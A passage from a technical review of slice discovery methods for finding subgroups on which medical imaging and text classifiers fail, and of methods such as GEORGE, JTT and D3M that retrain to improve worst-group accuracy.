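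The most extreme result in the 2025 study probably has a similar cause. The team trained a second classifier to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, using a collection of about 400,000 images. One discovered group in the test set contained 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, and accuracy on it was 5%. The model got only about 37 of the 738 lesions right, so it must have classified at least about 680 benign lesions as malignant, and the group consists almost entirely of false alarms. The team also set Domino's $\gamma$ to 50 for skin lesions, against 10 for X-rays, which gives the predictions more influence over the groups. The finding matters because false alarms can lead to needless biopsies, but the 5% figure doesn't mean that the model misses cancers. A classifier deliberately set to miss very few cancers could produce such a group.

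### Visible features and patient records

In the 2025 study, the groups found in X-rays did not match age, sex or ethnicity, whereas the groups found in skin images matched the size and colour of the lesion. Much of this difference comes from how the two collections are labelled. An outside embedding mainly reflects what is visible, and the skin collection has labels for visible features of each lesion, while the X-ray labels in that comparison mostly described the patient. Sex also matched the skin groups poorly.

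In the 2026 extension, the X-ray groups matched details of how each image was taken much more closely. Frontal and side views fell into separate groups, as did X-rays taken from front to back and from back to front. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran MCSD on an earlier version of the Stanford collection. Among healthy patients, all the sampled images from MCSD's error slice were left-side views.

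A feature that organises the groups doesn't necessarily explain the errors. For example, in the 2026 extension, accuracy was 87% on both frontal and side views, but two groups of mostly side views, A1 and A13, had accuracies of 91% and 85% despite similar profiles. For skin lesions, grouping by colour or area alone did not reveal the gaps that the discovered groups did.

Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, also found a weak match with patient attributes when they clustered a skin lesion classifier's own embedding. Their seven clusters, again from the same source, ranged from 0% to 66% malignant. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was worst in clusters with many malignant lesions. That pattern is hard to avoid, because if a share $p$ of a cluster is malignant, predicting $p$ for every lesion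 gives a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. For a cluster with 36% malignant lesions, this is 0.231, and the model scored 0.226, barely better than the constant guess. Its AUC of 0.61 in that cluster, compared with 0.82 in the best cluster, is clearer evidence of a weakness.

Descriptions of groups can also mislead doctors. Bissoto and colleagues suggest manual review for patients like those in group A0, where the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts. The group's profile describes men with a high body mass index, but sensitivity was 48% for all men and 47% for morbidly obese patients, about the same as overall. Sensitivity was 17% in a BiomedCLIP group described as older patients, but 45% for everyone over 60. They did not report sensitivity for all men with a high body mass index, so the model could still perform poorly on them. Until someone measures this, a hospital would do better to select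 patients with the clustering rule than with the group's description.

### Explaining a gap between men and women

Slices can also help explain a known performance gap. Earlier work had found that chest X-ray classifiers perform differently on men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of each. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason in two datasets, NIH ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. They trained a separate classifier on each dataset and scored the slices on held-out patients from the same dataset, repeating this with ten random splits.

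The method clusters the classifier's own embedding, after a small extra layer reduces it to 128 numbers. It trains this layer to predict the disease, so that the layer keeps the information the classifier uses. It then clusters ill and healthy patients separately with a Gaussian mixture and ranks the clusters by Brier score. Separating the two classes avoids comparing clusters with different shares of ill patients.

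For collapsed lungs, the best and worst slices contained different shares of X-rays with chest drains, the spurious cue that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found. In the paper's text, this difference is the reverse of what a drain shortcut would cause, which may be a slip, so the argument depends on two follow-up checks. First, the classifiers gave higher probabilities of a collapsed lung when a drain was present, in both ill and healthy patients of both sexes. Second, in the original CheXpert data, AUC differed significantly between men and women ($p<0.001$), and among patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of men but only 14.7% of women had a drain. Once the team made drains equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUC was no longer significant ($p>0.1$).

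This second check tests the effect of changing a group's proportions, so it supports the idea that a slice can predict that kind of shift. The evidence is limited because the ten splits reuse the same patients and a non-significant result doesn't prove that the gap is zero.

For atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, the slices suggested a cue that the researchers had not known about. They saw wires from heart monitors (ECG cables) in many images and labelled 100 X-rays from each of four slices:

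| Patients | Worst slice, share with ECG cables | Best slice, share with ECG cables |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

The classifier makes mistakes on healthy patients with cables and on ill patients without them, as one would expect if it treats the cables as a sign of disease. The team needed only 400 labels to find this pattern, but the labellers were not medical experts. The team also didn't repeat the balancing check for cables, so it remains a hypothesis that cables explain the gap between men and women in atelectasis.

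### Estimating missing records

CAPRA, the method that *Beyond Metadata* introduced in July 2026, looks for groups that a doctor can name even when most of the patient and scanner records are missing. Separate models estimate attributes such as age band, sex, camera or image quality from each image. CAPRA then uses a small set of images with real records to correct the estimated probabilities:

$$q = (1-\lambda)\,\text{softmax}(s/\tau) + \lambda\, C_{\hat v}.$$

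Here $s$ lists the raw scores for an attribute's possible values. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and $\tau$ controls how confident the probabilities are. $\hat v$ is the most likely value, and $C_{\hat v}$ records how often each true value occurs when the model predicts $\hat v$. $\lambda$ balances the two parts. On photographs of the retina, most of the improvement came once 2% to 5% of the images had real records.

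The team tested CAPRA on retinal photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays, scoring its groups on data from the same collections. They compared it with clusters of the images alone and with ExMap, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influenced a prediction. The table gives the share of images for which CAPRA's groups agreed with the attribute most closely linked to failure, and the performance gap that each set of groups showed:

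| Images | CAPRA's agreement | Gap, real records | Gap, CAPRA | Gap, ExMap | Gap, image clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 83.3% | 4.9 | 19.0 | 36.3 | 38.6 |
| Skin lesions | 81.7% | 33.4 | 10.8 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 70.5% | 6.3 | 22.5 | 63.1 | 81.3 |

CAPRA's groups were easier to interpret than the clusters, but they gave poor estimates of the gaps between real groups. The estimated gap was 14 points too large on retinal images, 16 points too large on X-rays, and 23 points too small on skin lesions. The other two methods had larger errors on retinal images and X-rays but smaller errors on skin lesions. A hospital could use CAPRA to decide which records to collect, but it would need the real records to measure the gap.

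The CAPRA team ran one external test. They trained a classifier on retinal photographs from one collection and tested it on another, taken with handheld cameras, which they had not used for calibration or tuning. Balanced accuracy was 69.1% on the handheld images, compared with 80.2% on the original source. They reported only overall scores for the handheld images, so the test doesn't show whether CAPRA's groups predicted where the classifier got worse. The team calls for validation at more sites.

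### Adding reports and scanner records

*A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, February 2026) extends Domino to use data that hospitals often have besides the image, namely radiologists' reports and the technical records stored with each X-ray. The framework turns the records into short sentences, embeds the images, reports and sentences with BiomedCLIP, and concatenates the embeddings. It describes a slice using words that are more common in the slice's reports and records than in those of correctly classified images.

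They planted three weaknesses in classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of X-rays and reports from Boston:

- a spurious link between medical devices and the absence of a collapsed lung;
- a shortage of side views among patients with an enlarged heart;
- wrong labels on 30% of frontal X-rays that showed a medical finding.

They ran each test 100 times, training on 1,000 images and searching 300 test images from the same source, of which a fifth belonged to the weak group. The table gives average precision-at-10:

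| Information used for clustering | Spurious cue | Rare view | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Images and technical records | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Images, reports and technical records | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Reports and technical records | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Technical records only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No clustering, all mistakes together | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

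The technical records did best on the rare view because they list the view directly. This is useful in practice, but counting errors by view would probably find the same weakness. With noisy labels, only three of the seven combinations tested beat the baseline with no clustering, and image clusters did not beat it. More than half the runs with technical records alone found no valid slice.

The results are also optimistic because, in each run, Liu and colleagues reported the slice with the highest precision-at-10 out of up to five, which they could identify only because they knew the planted group. They also searched for slices and scored them on the same 300 images. However, the descriptions were often helpful. For the frontal X-rays with noisy labels, the word "portable" kept appearing, because staff usually take portable X-rays from the front. A hospital that writes its reports differently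 might not get this clue.

### Searching recorded patient variables

AFISP, a framework from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, does without image embeddings. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, used it to search health records for groups on which a model ranks patients poorly. The model predicts which patients will deteriorate in hospital. The user chooses variables $W$, and AFISP looks for the region $S$ of their values where the average loss is highest:

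$$\max_{S}\; E\big[\ell \mid W\in S\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(W\in S)=\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of patients in the region. AFISP tries different values of $\alpha$ and keeps the largest region on which performance falls below a chosen limit. A second algorithm then describes the patients in this region with simple rules that combine up to three variables. AFISP keeps the rules whose groups have a large enough effect and performance significantly below the limit after correction for multiple tests.

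The team searched 91 variables, including more than 80 illnesses, in 60,998 hospital stays. The model had an AUC of 0.986 overall but 0.919 on the worst 5%. AFISP returned 13 groups, nine of which combined two variables. The model performed worst on a group of 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, with an AUC of 0.81. Checking one variable at a time would have missed that combination.

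An exhaustive search of all 34,716 groups defined by at most two variables found 748 on which the model performed poorly, many of them overlapping. These included all 13 that AFISP found. In simulations with one planted group, the exhaustive search found it 95% of the time and AFISP 83% of the time, but AFISP was much faster when there were many variables. AFISP can also show that the model performs poorly on some part of the population even when no simple rule describes that part.

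The developers had trained the model at one hospital and evaluated it on patients from all five hospitals in the same network. The evaluation therefore included new sites, but the team both found and scored the groups on that data, without then testing them elsewhere. They list the lack of data from outside the network as a limitation.

Recorded variables and image embeddings can reveal different weaknesses. AFISP, which uses recorded variables, could identify patients with both anaemia and lung disease, a combination that an X-ray embedding might not represent. It defines its groups exactly, so another hospital can count the same kind of patient if it records the variables in the same way. But AFISP would miss the effect of ECG cables unless someone had recorded them. An embedding can reveal cables, pacemakers or an unusual view even if nobody recorded them, although someone then has to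 work out what the images share. Neither approach can find a group that is absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of patients with HIV.

### What happens at another hospital

Studies of recorded patient groups give some idea of how well subgroup results transfer. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of classifiers on the Boston X-rays and tested them on collections from other sites. They measured each classifier's gap in error rates between groups such as patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100, and checked whether the classifiers with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere.

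For fluid around the lung, models' gaps between age groups in Boston had a correlation of 0.98 with their gaps elsewhere. For collapsed lungs, the correlation for groups defined by sex and race was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, five had negative correlations and three had positive ones below 0.5. Overall performance transferred much more consistently. A hospital that chooses the model with the smallest gap at the developer's site may therefore not get the smallest gap among its own patients.

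*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) examined patients in different intensive care units. The relationships between several variables differed by type of unit, probably because the type of unit depended on why the patient had been admitted. A forecast that adjusts only the proportions of patient groups would not account for these differences.

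A model's mix of errors can change considerably at a new hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained two chest radiograph classifiers on the NIH collection and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi (*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, November 2026). One classifier's average AUC on the eight findings shared with Stanford fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. But with the decision thresholds chosen at NIH, its sensitivity fell from 42.4% to 0.8% for fluid in the lungs and from 40.9% to 13.6% for an enlarged heart. The model still ranked patients well, but too few scores were above the old thresholds.

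The same study allows a rough check on positive predictions, the kind of group that dominated the results of Bissoto and colleagues. The classifier's positive predictions were right 36% of the time at NIH, 53% at Stanford and 43% in Hanoi, so an estimate from NIH would have been too low at both other sites. Some of this difference may come from the labels, since a program extracted NIH's from reports, while radiologists agreed on those at Stanford and in Hanoi. The mix of findings also differed between sites.

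A feature's relationship to model error can reverse between sites. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly a heatmap of the model's evidence concentrated on the chest. At NIH, after the team adjusted for the model's confidence, one classifier's positive predictions were slightly more often wrong when the evidence was concentrated there. In Hanoi, such predictions were more often right. An error detector that used the relationship learned at NIH therefore did worse in Hanoi than one that ignored the heatmaps. A rule that assigns images to weak groups could fail in the same way, although this detector was not a slice discovery method.

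A hospital may also get no warning when differences in how images are taken lower a model's performance. Halimi and colleagues note that outlier detectors can miss such differences when they are subtle.

### Before and after deployment

If a developer reports slices where its model still performs poorly on new images from the developer's own site, a hospital can conclude that the model has failed on such images at that site. The hospital then has good reason to look for the same kinds of images locally, but the finding isn't enough to predict the local error rate. Finding no weak slices at the developer's site doesn't show that the model is safe elsewhere.

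A hospital with an archive of confirmed diagnoses can do better by running the model on past images without using the results in patients' care. It can search one part of the archive for groups where the model performs poorly, then measure the model's performance on those groups in a later part. This would also provide the test under shift that published studies lack. The hospital should compare each group with all other images that received the same prediction. Otherwise, it may rediscover groups like A5, which mostly reflect the model's false alarms.

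After deployment, the hospital would have to measure several things again:

| What to measure | Why the earlier result may not hold | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's share of patients | Referrals and imaging practices differ | New images and a fixed rule for assigning them |
| What each group contains | A new scanner can change the embedding or the predictions | A sample of images for an expert to inspect |
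| Errors within each group | The patients or the link between cue and disease may differ | Confirmed diagnoses |
| The decision threshold | Scores can shift even when the ranking stays good | Confirmed diagnoses for ill and healthy patients |
| New weak groups | The earlier data may not have contained them | A fresh search on local data |

Bissoto and colleagues propose assigning each new patient to a group and alerting the doctor if the model did badly on that group in validation. This needs no diagnosis, so it could work immediately. For A5, though, the doctor would mostly learn from the alert that the model had made a positive prediction. The alert would also keep using the old error rate until someone checked it.

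*AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a 2026 guide to monitoring such products, recommends choosing in advance which groups to monitor, including technical ones such as scanner manufacturer and image quality. These groups are easier to follow over time than clusters because a software update doesn't change which scanner took an image. Discovered slices can then suggest more groups to monitor.

Confirming the errors takes many patients. To estimate a sensitivity near 50% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs about 96 ill patients from the group, or 640 group members if 15% of them are ill. If the group makes up 5% of all patients, the hospital needs about 12,800 patients in total, or a way to select group members for extra checks. It also has to confirm diagnoses for some patients with negative predictions, because checking only positive predictions would not reveal missed cases.

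## Whether training on inferred groups protects the worst group

Once a team has found a weak group, group DRO can improve the model's performance on it, but this method needs a group label for every training example. If slices could replace those labels, the team could protect groups that nobody had recorded. How well this works depends on how many mistakes in the slices group DRO can tolerate. Some researchers also doubt that the slices are necessary, because the model's errors already show which examples need more weight.

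### Retraining with GEORGE's clusters

Sohoni and colleagues trained new models on four datasets using group DRO, with GEORGE's clusters in place of true group labels. On average, this cut the error rate on the worst known group by 22%, compared with 51% when group DRO used the true group labels.

| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, GEORGE | Relative cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
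| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 35% |
| Digits | 93.9% | 95.7% | 30% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 22% |
| Skin lesions that needed a biopsy (AUC) | 0.875 | 0.876 | 1% |

The average of 22% is easy to confuse with another result in the same paper, a gain of "up to 22 percentage points" in worst-group accuracy. That gain occurred only on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy rose from 60.7% to 83.3%, and it depended on how the validation images were weighted. GEORGE saves several versions of the model during training and keeps the one with the best worst-cluster accuracy on validation data. For the results in the table, the researchers weighted the Waterbirds validation images so that each group had the same share as in training. For the 83.3% result, they dropped the weights, which made the rare groups count for more. Choosing the model still used no group labels, but when validation data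 resemble the training data, worst-group accuracy should be closer to the table's 76.2%.

### How cluster mistakes affect group DRO

Group DRO uses the average loss of each group it receives. If a share $p$ of a cluster comes from the weak group, that average is

$$L_{\text{cluster}} = p\,L_{\text{weak}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{other}}.$$

In the Waterbirds cluster that best matched waterbirds on land, $p$ was about 0.19. Suppose the loss is 2.0 on those images and 0.1 on the others. The cluster's average loss is then 0.46, so group DRO would give priority to a cluster whose images all had a moderate loss of 0.5. When group DRO does raise the mixed cluster's weight, about four fifths of the images that get more weight are not waterbirds on land. The higher weight still helps, because the share of waterbirds on land in the cluster is nearly four times their 5% share of all waterbirds in the training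 set.

The clusters can also leave out part of the weak group. On CelebA, this seems to have done less harm than mixing the weak group with other examples. GEORGE's usual clusters captured about 88% of the blond men, but blond men made up only about 14% of the matching cluster, and worst-group accuracy reached 53.7%. With embeddings from BiT, a large network trained on other images, the matching cluster held only 68% of the blond men, but they made up 93% of it. Worst-group accuracy then reached 87.3%, close to the 89.3% with true group labels. On the other three datasets, BiT's embeddings gave worse results than the model's own features.

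Clustering mistakes also affect the choice of model. Choosing the Waterbirds model by its accuracy on the true worst group in the validation set raised GEORGE's worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to 83.8%.

### Training on the errors alone

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, left out the clusters. Their method, JTT, has three steps:

1. Train a model with standard training, but stop after $T$ passes through the data.
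2. Collect the training examples that this model misclassifies into an error set $E$.
3. Train a new model in which each example in $E$ counts $\lambda$ times.

The second model minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The first model has to stop early because a network that fits every training image would leave the error set empty.

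The researchers tested JTT on two image datasets and two text datasets. One text task uses the MNLI sentence pairs, in which negation words are a spurious cue. The other is to recognise toxic online comments, where mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are the cue. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
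| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, true labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO on average. On toxic comments, simply balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels did about as well as group DRO, which makes the result there less impressive.

The misclassified examples come from several groups. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it. The paper's figures imply that about 53% of the error set were waterbirds on water, the group where the spurious cue gives the right answer, and about 27% were landbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suggest that waterbirds on water are in the error set because only 23% of the training data are waterbirds.

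Without those images, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. But it was still 86.0% when the team replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group. So JTT seems to work by changing the mix of groups, and it matters little which individual images the first model got wrong.

The error set and GEORGE's best Waterbirds cluster contain almost the same share of waterbirds on land. This is unsurprising because GEORGE clustered those images only by their position relative to the decision boundary. On this dataset, clustering isolated the worst group no better than the error set did.

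JTT works better when the error set stays fixed. Updating the set with the new model's errors every 10 passes gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when updating every 50. CVaR DRO, a related method, continually refocuses training on the examples with the highest current loss. Its worst-group accuracy was only 75.9%, and waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the examples it focused on.

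### Tuning without group labels

JTT doesn't use group labels for training, but it does use them to choose its settings, including $T$ and $\lambda$. The researchers kept the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, most of the benefit disappeared:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
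|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from failures | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

When tuned without group labels, JTT did worse than standard training tuned with them, which scored 72.6% and 47.2%. Tuning for average accuracy tends to favour longer training and weaker penalties on large weights, which suit the common groups.

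JTT doesn't need many group labels. On Waterbirds, it reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy with 119 labeled validation images, though only 76.0% with half as many. But a team can't provide these labels for a group it doesn't know about.

A good argument for clusters is that a team without group labels can tune on GEORGE's worst-cluster accuracy. The gains in the first table all came from models chosen that way. A team can't tune on a list of errors instead, because every model has zero accuracy on its own errors.

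### Removing harmful training examples

D3M removes examples from the training set instead of giving some of them more weight. In the D3M paper, Jain and colleagues approximate how well a model trained on a set $D$ would do on a validation example $z$ by a simple sum:

$$f_z(D)\approx\sum_{i\in D}\tau_i(z).$$

The coefficient $\tau_i(z)$ is positive if training example $i$ helps the model on $z$ and negative if it hurts. The team estimates these coefficients from gradients, much as InfEmbed estimates influence, and averages them over 100 models, each trained on half the data. For each group $g$, they then average the coefficients over the group's validation examples to get $\tau_i(g)$, and give each training example the score

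$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}},$$

where $\ell_g$ is the original model's loss on group $g$. Groups with a high loss count for more. D3M removes every training example with a negative score and trains a new model on the rest.

Suppose two groups have losses of 1.0 and 0.2, giving them weights of 0.69 and 0.31. A training image with a coefficient of $-0.3$ for the first group and $0.4$ for the second scores about $-0.08$. D3M would remove it, even though it helps the second group more than it hurts the first.

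On a version of CelebA where the task is to tell old faces from young ones, balancing the groups would have required discarding 30,000 images, but D3M improved performance on the worst group by removing about 10,000. Many of the images in the most harmful categories seemed to be mislabeled, for example with platinum blond hair recorded as grey.

D3M needs group labels for the validation set. AUTO-D3M, the variant without them, looks for validation examples that depend on different training examples from the rest. For each class, it puts the coefficients in a table with one row per validation example and finds the direction in which the rows vary most (the first principal component). It splits the class along this direction, treats the two parts as groups and runs D3M. Worst-group accuracy was:

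| Method | Group labels | CelebA, age | CelebA, blond hair | Waterbirds | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| AUTO-D3M | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| JTT | Validation | 61.0% | 81.6% | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

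AUTO-D3M's results are very strong for a method without group labels, but some depend on information from outside the training data. For the sentence pairs, researchers who already knew that negation was the cue looked at the components and picked one that separated examples with and without it. On Waterbirds, the validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, when it would contain about 14 at the training proportions. The much larger training set has only 56. The method also always puts 35% of a class in the weaker group, which may be far from the true share.

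The team also tested AUTO-D3M on four ImageNet classes with no recorded groups. They described each suspected weakness in words and sorted the test images by hand. AUTO-D3M raised accuracy on the weaker group from 22.6% to 39.3% for red wolves, and from 35.6% to 50.5% for strawberries that were not on a plate. For tench, it raised accuracy only from 78.1% to 80.0%, while D3M with hand-assigned validation groups reached 86.9%. Each class had only 50 test images.

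Comparing figures across papers is risky. On Waterbirds, the D3M paper reports 63.6% for JTT, compared with 86.7% in JTT's own paper, and 72.5% for group DRO instead of 91.4%. The D3M experiments used a smaller network and different training settings. Standard training scores between 57.9% and 72.6% across the D3M, GEORGE and JTT papers, so a method's absolute score means little without the baseline from the same experiment.

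### Adding images along a failure direction

A failure direction can show which new images to collect. Jain and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, after removing most of one subclass from each broad class. They set aside a pool of extra images, ranked them by the SVM's decision value and added those most like the model's mistakes to the training set. This improved accuracy on the rare subclasses more than adding random images or those on which the model was least confident. With 100 added images per broad class, overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.0%, compared with 71.2% when the added images were chosen at random.

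Without a pool of extra images, a team can give more weight to the training images that the SVM flags. The researchers doubled the weight of these images in the age task on CelebA and compared the result with doubling the weight of all young men and older women:

| Group | Original model | Flagged images doubled | True weak groups doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 56.8% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Older women | 54.2% | 56.8% | 56.9% |

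The flags worked almost as well as the true labels, but both produced only small gains. With the flagged images doubled, accuracy was still more than 30 points lower on the weak groups than on the other two.

They also used the captions of the hard directions, such as a white cat on grass, to generate 100 images per CIFAR-10 class, and retrained the model's last layer with these images. Accuracy on real test images that resembled the hard captions improved more than it did with generic generated images, but overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%. They again used CLIP to choose both the captions and the test images, so the improvement isn't an independent check.

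### Rewriting text in unbalanced slices

*AIA²* takes the idea of adding examples and uses it on text. It joins each text's embedding to the model's predictions for that text, links the text to its nearest neighbours, and divides the network into slices. It then compares the mix of labels in each slice with the mix in the whole training set. If 20% of all tweets have a label but only 5% of those in a slice do, that label has a deficit of 15 percentage points in the slice.

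For labels with a deficit, the method picks the slice's examples with the highest loss and uses a language model to rewrite them without changing the label. It keeps rewrites that differ in meaning from the original but get similar predictions, adds them to the training set, and trains again. The team ran eight rounds. A topic that nearly always appears with one label can act as a spurious cue, and the added examples weaken the link between topic and label. But the method chooses slices by their mix of labels, not their error rate, so it may add examples to slices where the model already does well.

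The comparison used the same base model for every method and averaged five runs. On the three classification tasks, worst-group accuracy was:

| Method | Disaster tweets | Business reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | 70.4% | 78.8% | 56.4% |
| JTT | 68.7% | 79.4% | 52.0% |
| Group DRO, recorded groups | 71.5% | 76.7% | 54.9% |
| AIA² | 71.8% | 80.9% | 57.7% |
| AIA² with random slices | 70.8% | 80.0% | 55.2% |

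Group DRO did worse than GEORGE on two of the three tasks, even though it was given the recorded groups. A method that infers groups can therefore beat one that has the true labels. AIA² came first on every task, but its lead over the best competitor was at most 1.5 points. With a different base model, it lost to JTT on the tweets and tied for first on the other two tasks.

### Removing a concept without retraining

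A company may be unable to retrain a model it has bought. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) change only what the model computes when it receives an image, without retraining it. They cut held-out images into patches and break the network's activations on these patches into about ten "concepts" per class. Each concept is a direction in the embedding, such as one that responds to open water.

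For each misclassified image with activations $a$, the method takes a step that would correct the prediction:

$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L,$$

where $L$ is the loss and $d$ the size of the step. Suppose the model mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird. The bird is in the picture, so the step mostly adds the missing evidence the model relies on, which is water. For a landbird on water that the model calls a waterbird, the step removes the water. A concept gets a high score if such steps often switch it on for missed waterbirds and off for false ones. The method subtracts all concepts that score above 0.55 from the activations of each new image, restores the activations to their original length, and lets the last layer make its prediction.

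On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% and overall accuracy from 82.1% to 86.4%. Removing the same number of random concepts gave a worst-group accuracy of 43.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%.

The method uses no group labels when it runs, but Vitry and colleagues chose the patch size, number of concepts and threshold partly by checking which concepts matched the known backgrounds in Waterbirds. They reused these settings unchanged for CelebA, so the gain on CelebA is better evidence of what a user without labels could expect. Random removal gave 45.4% on CelebA, but this result varied so much between runs (a spread of 17.9 points) that the advantage of the chosen concepts is uncertain.

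### Retraining on a discovered patient group

In the October 2026 medical study, Bissoto and colleagues tried group DRO on A10, one of the groups they had discovered. A10 had the second-lowest accuracy for detecting an enlarged heart, and they had noticed that it contained many X-rays with pacemakers. They labelled each X-ray by whether it belonged to A10, and used only these group labels for training and tuning. Balanced accuracy on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%.

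The improvement carried over to a real attribute that the labels captured only partly, which is encouraging. But only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, and an accuracy of about 70% on that many images has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. The difference between the two models is more certain than that because both were tested on the same images, but a gain of 3.2 points could still be due to chance. The researchers also picked A10 after looking at its images, so the process was not fully automatic.

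### What a gain proves

A method can help the worst group without finding it. Replacing AIA²'s slices with random ones of the same sizes lowered worst-group scores by only 0.9 to 2.7 points across five datasets. On business reviews, the version with random slices still beat all the competing methods. Much of the benefit therefore came from the rewritten examples and the repeated training. On one collection of security documents, agreement between the slices and the recorded groups was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, but AIA² still had the best worst-group score there.

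The CelebA result for gradient probes is similar. None of the concepts the method removed matched gender closely, and many responded to hair, lips or eye make-up. Removing them may have helped because these features partly reveal gender. The gain doesn't show that the method discovered the group "blond men".

Retraining can fail to help a subgroup even when the clusters identify it accurately. On skin lesions, GEORGE separated the benign images without a coloured patch almost perfectly, once the team combined the clusters that divided them. But retraining lowered the AUC on these images from 0.922 to 0.912. Training with the true labels gave 0.923, almost no improvement, so the clusters weren't the cause. These lesions may be harder to classify because the images lack the necessary information, which giving them more weight can't supply.

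Removing a correctly identified cue can lower worst-group accuracy. Vitry and colleagues trained a model on coloured digits and found concepts that matched the colours. When they searched a set in which colour and digit were unrelated, removing the concepts they found lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 15.0%. Removing random concepts lowered it further, to 4.6%, so the method had found something specific to colour. The researchers suspect that the colour concepts also carried information about the digits' shapes.

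A convincing test of discovered groups needs to compare retraining on them with retraining on random groups of the same size, to measure how much the grouping contributes. It also needs a comparison with retraining on the true groups, to measure how much improvement is possible.

### Which gains were measured on shifted data

In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in only half the test images, a far smaller share than in training. The age task on CelebA and the CIFAR-100 test also change the proportions of groups between training and testing. These shifts are limited, because all three tests keep the same groups and draw their images from the same collections as the training data. A higher worst-group accuracy should therefore carry over to other mixes of these groups, but not necessarily to other kinds of shift.

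In the other results, the test data differ less from the training data. The usual CelebA test set for blond hair keeps the imbalance of the training data and contains only 180 blond men. AIA²'s test texts came from the same collections as its training data and covered the same disasters and businesses. The pacemaker X-rays came from the same hospital system as the rest, so the 73.2% doesn't show whether retraining would help patients elsewhere.
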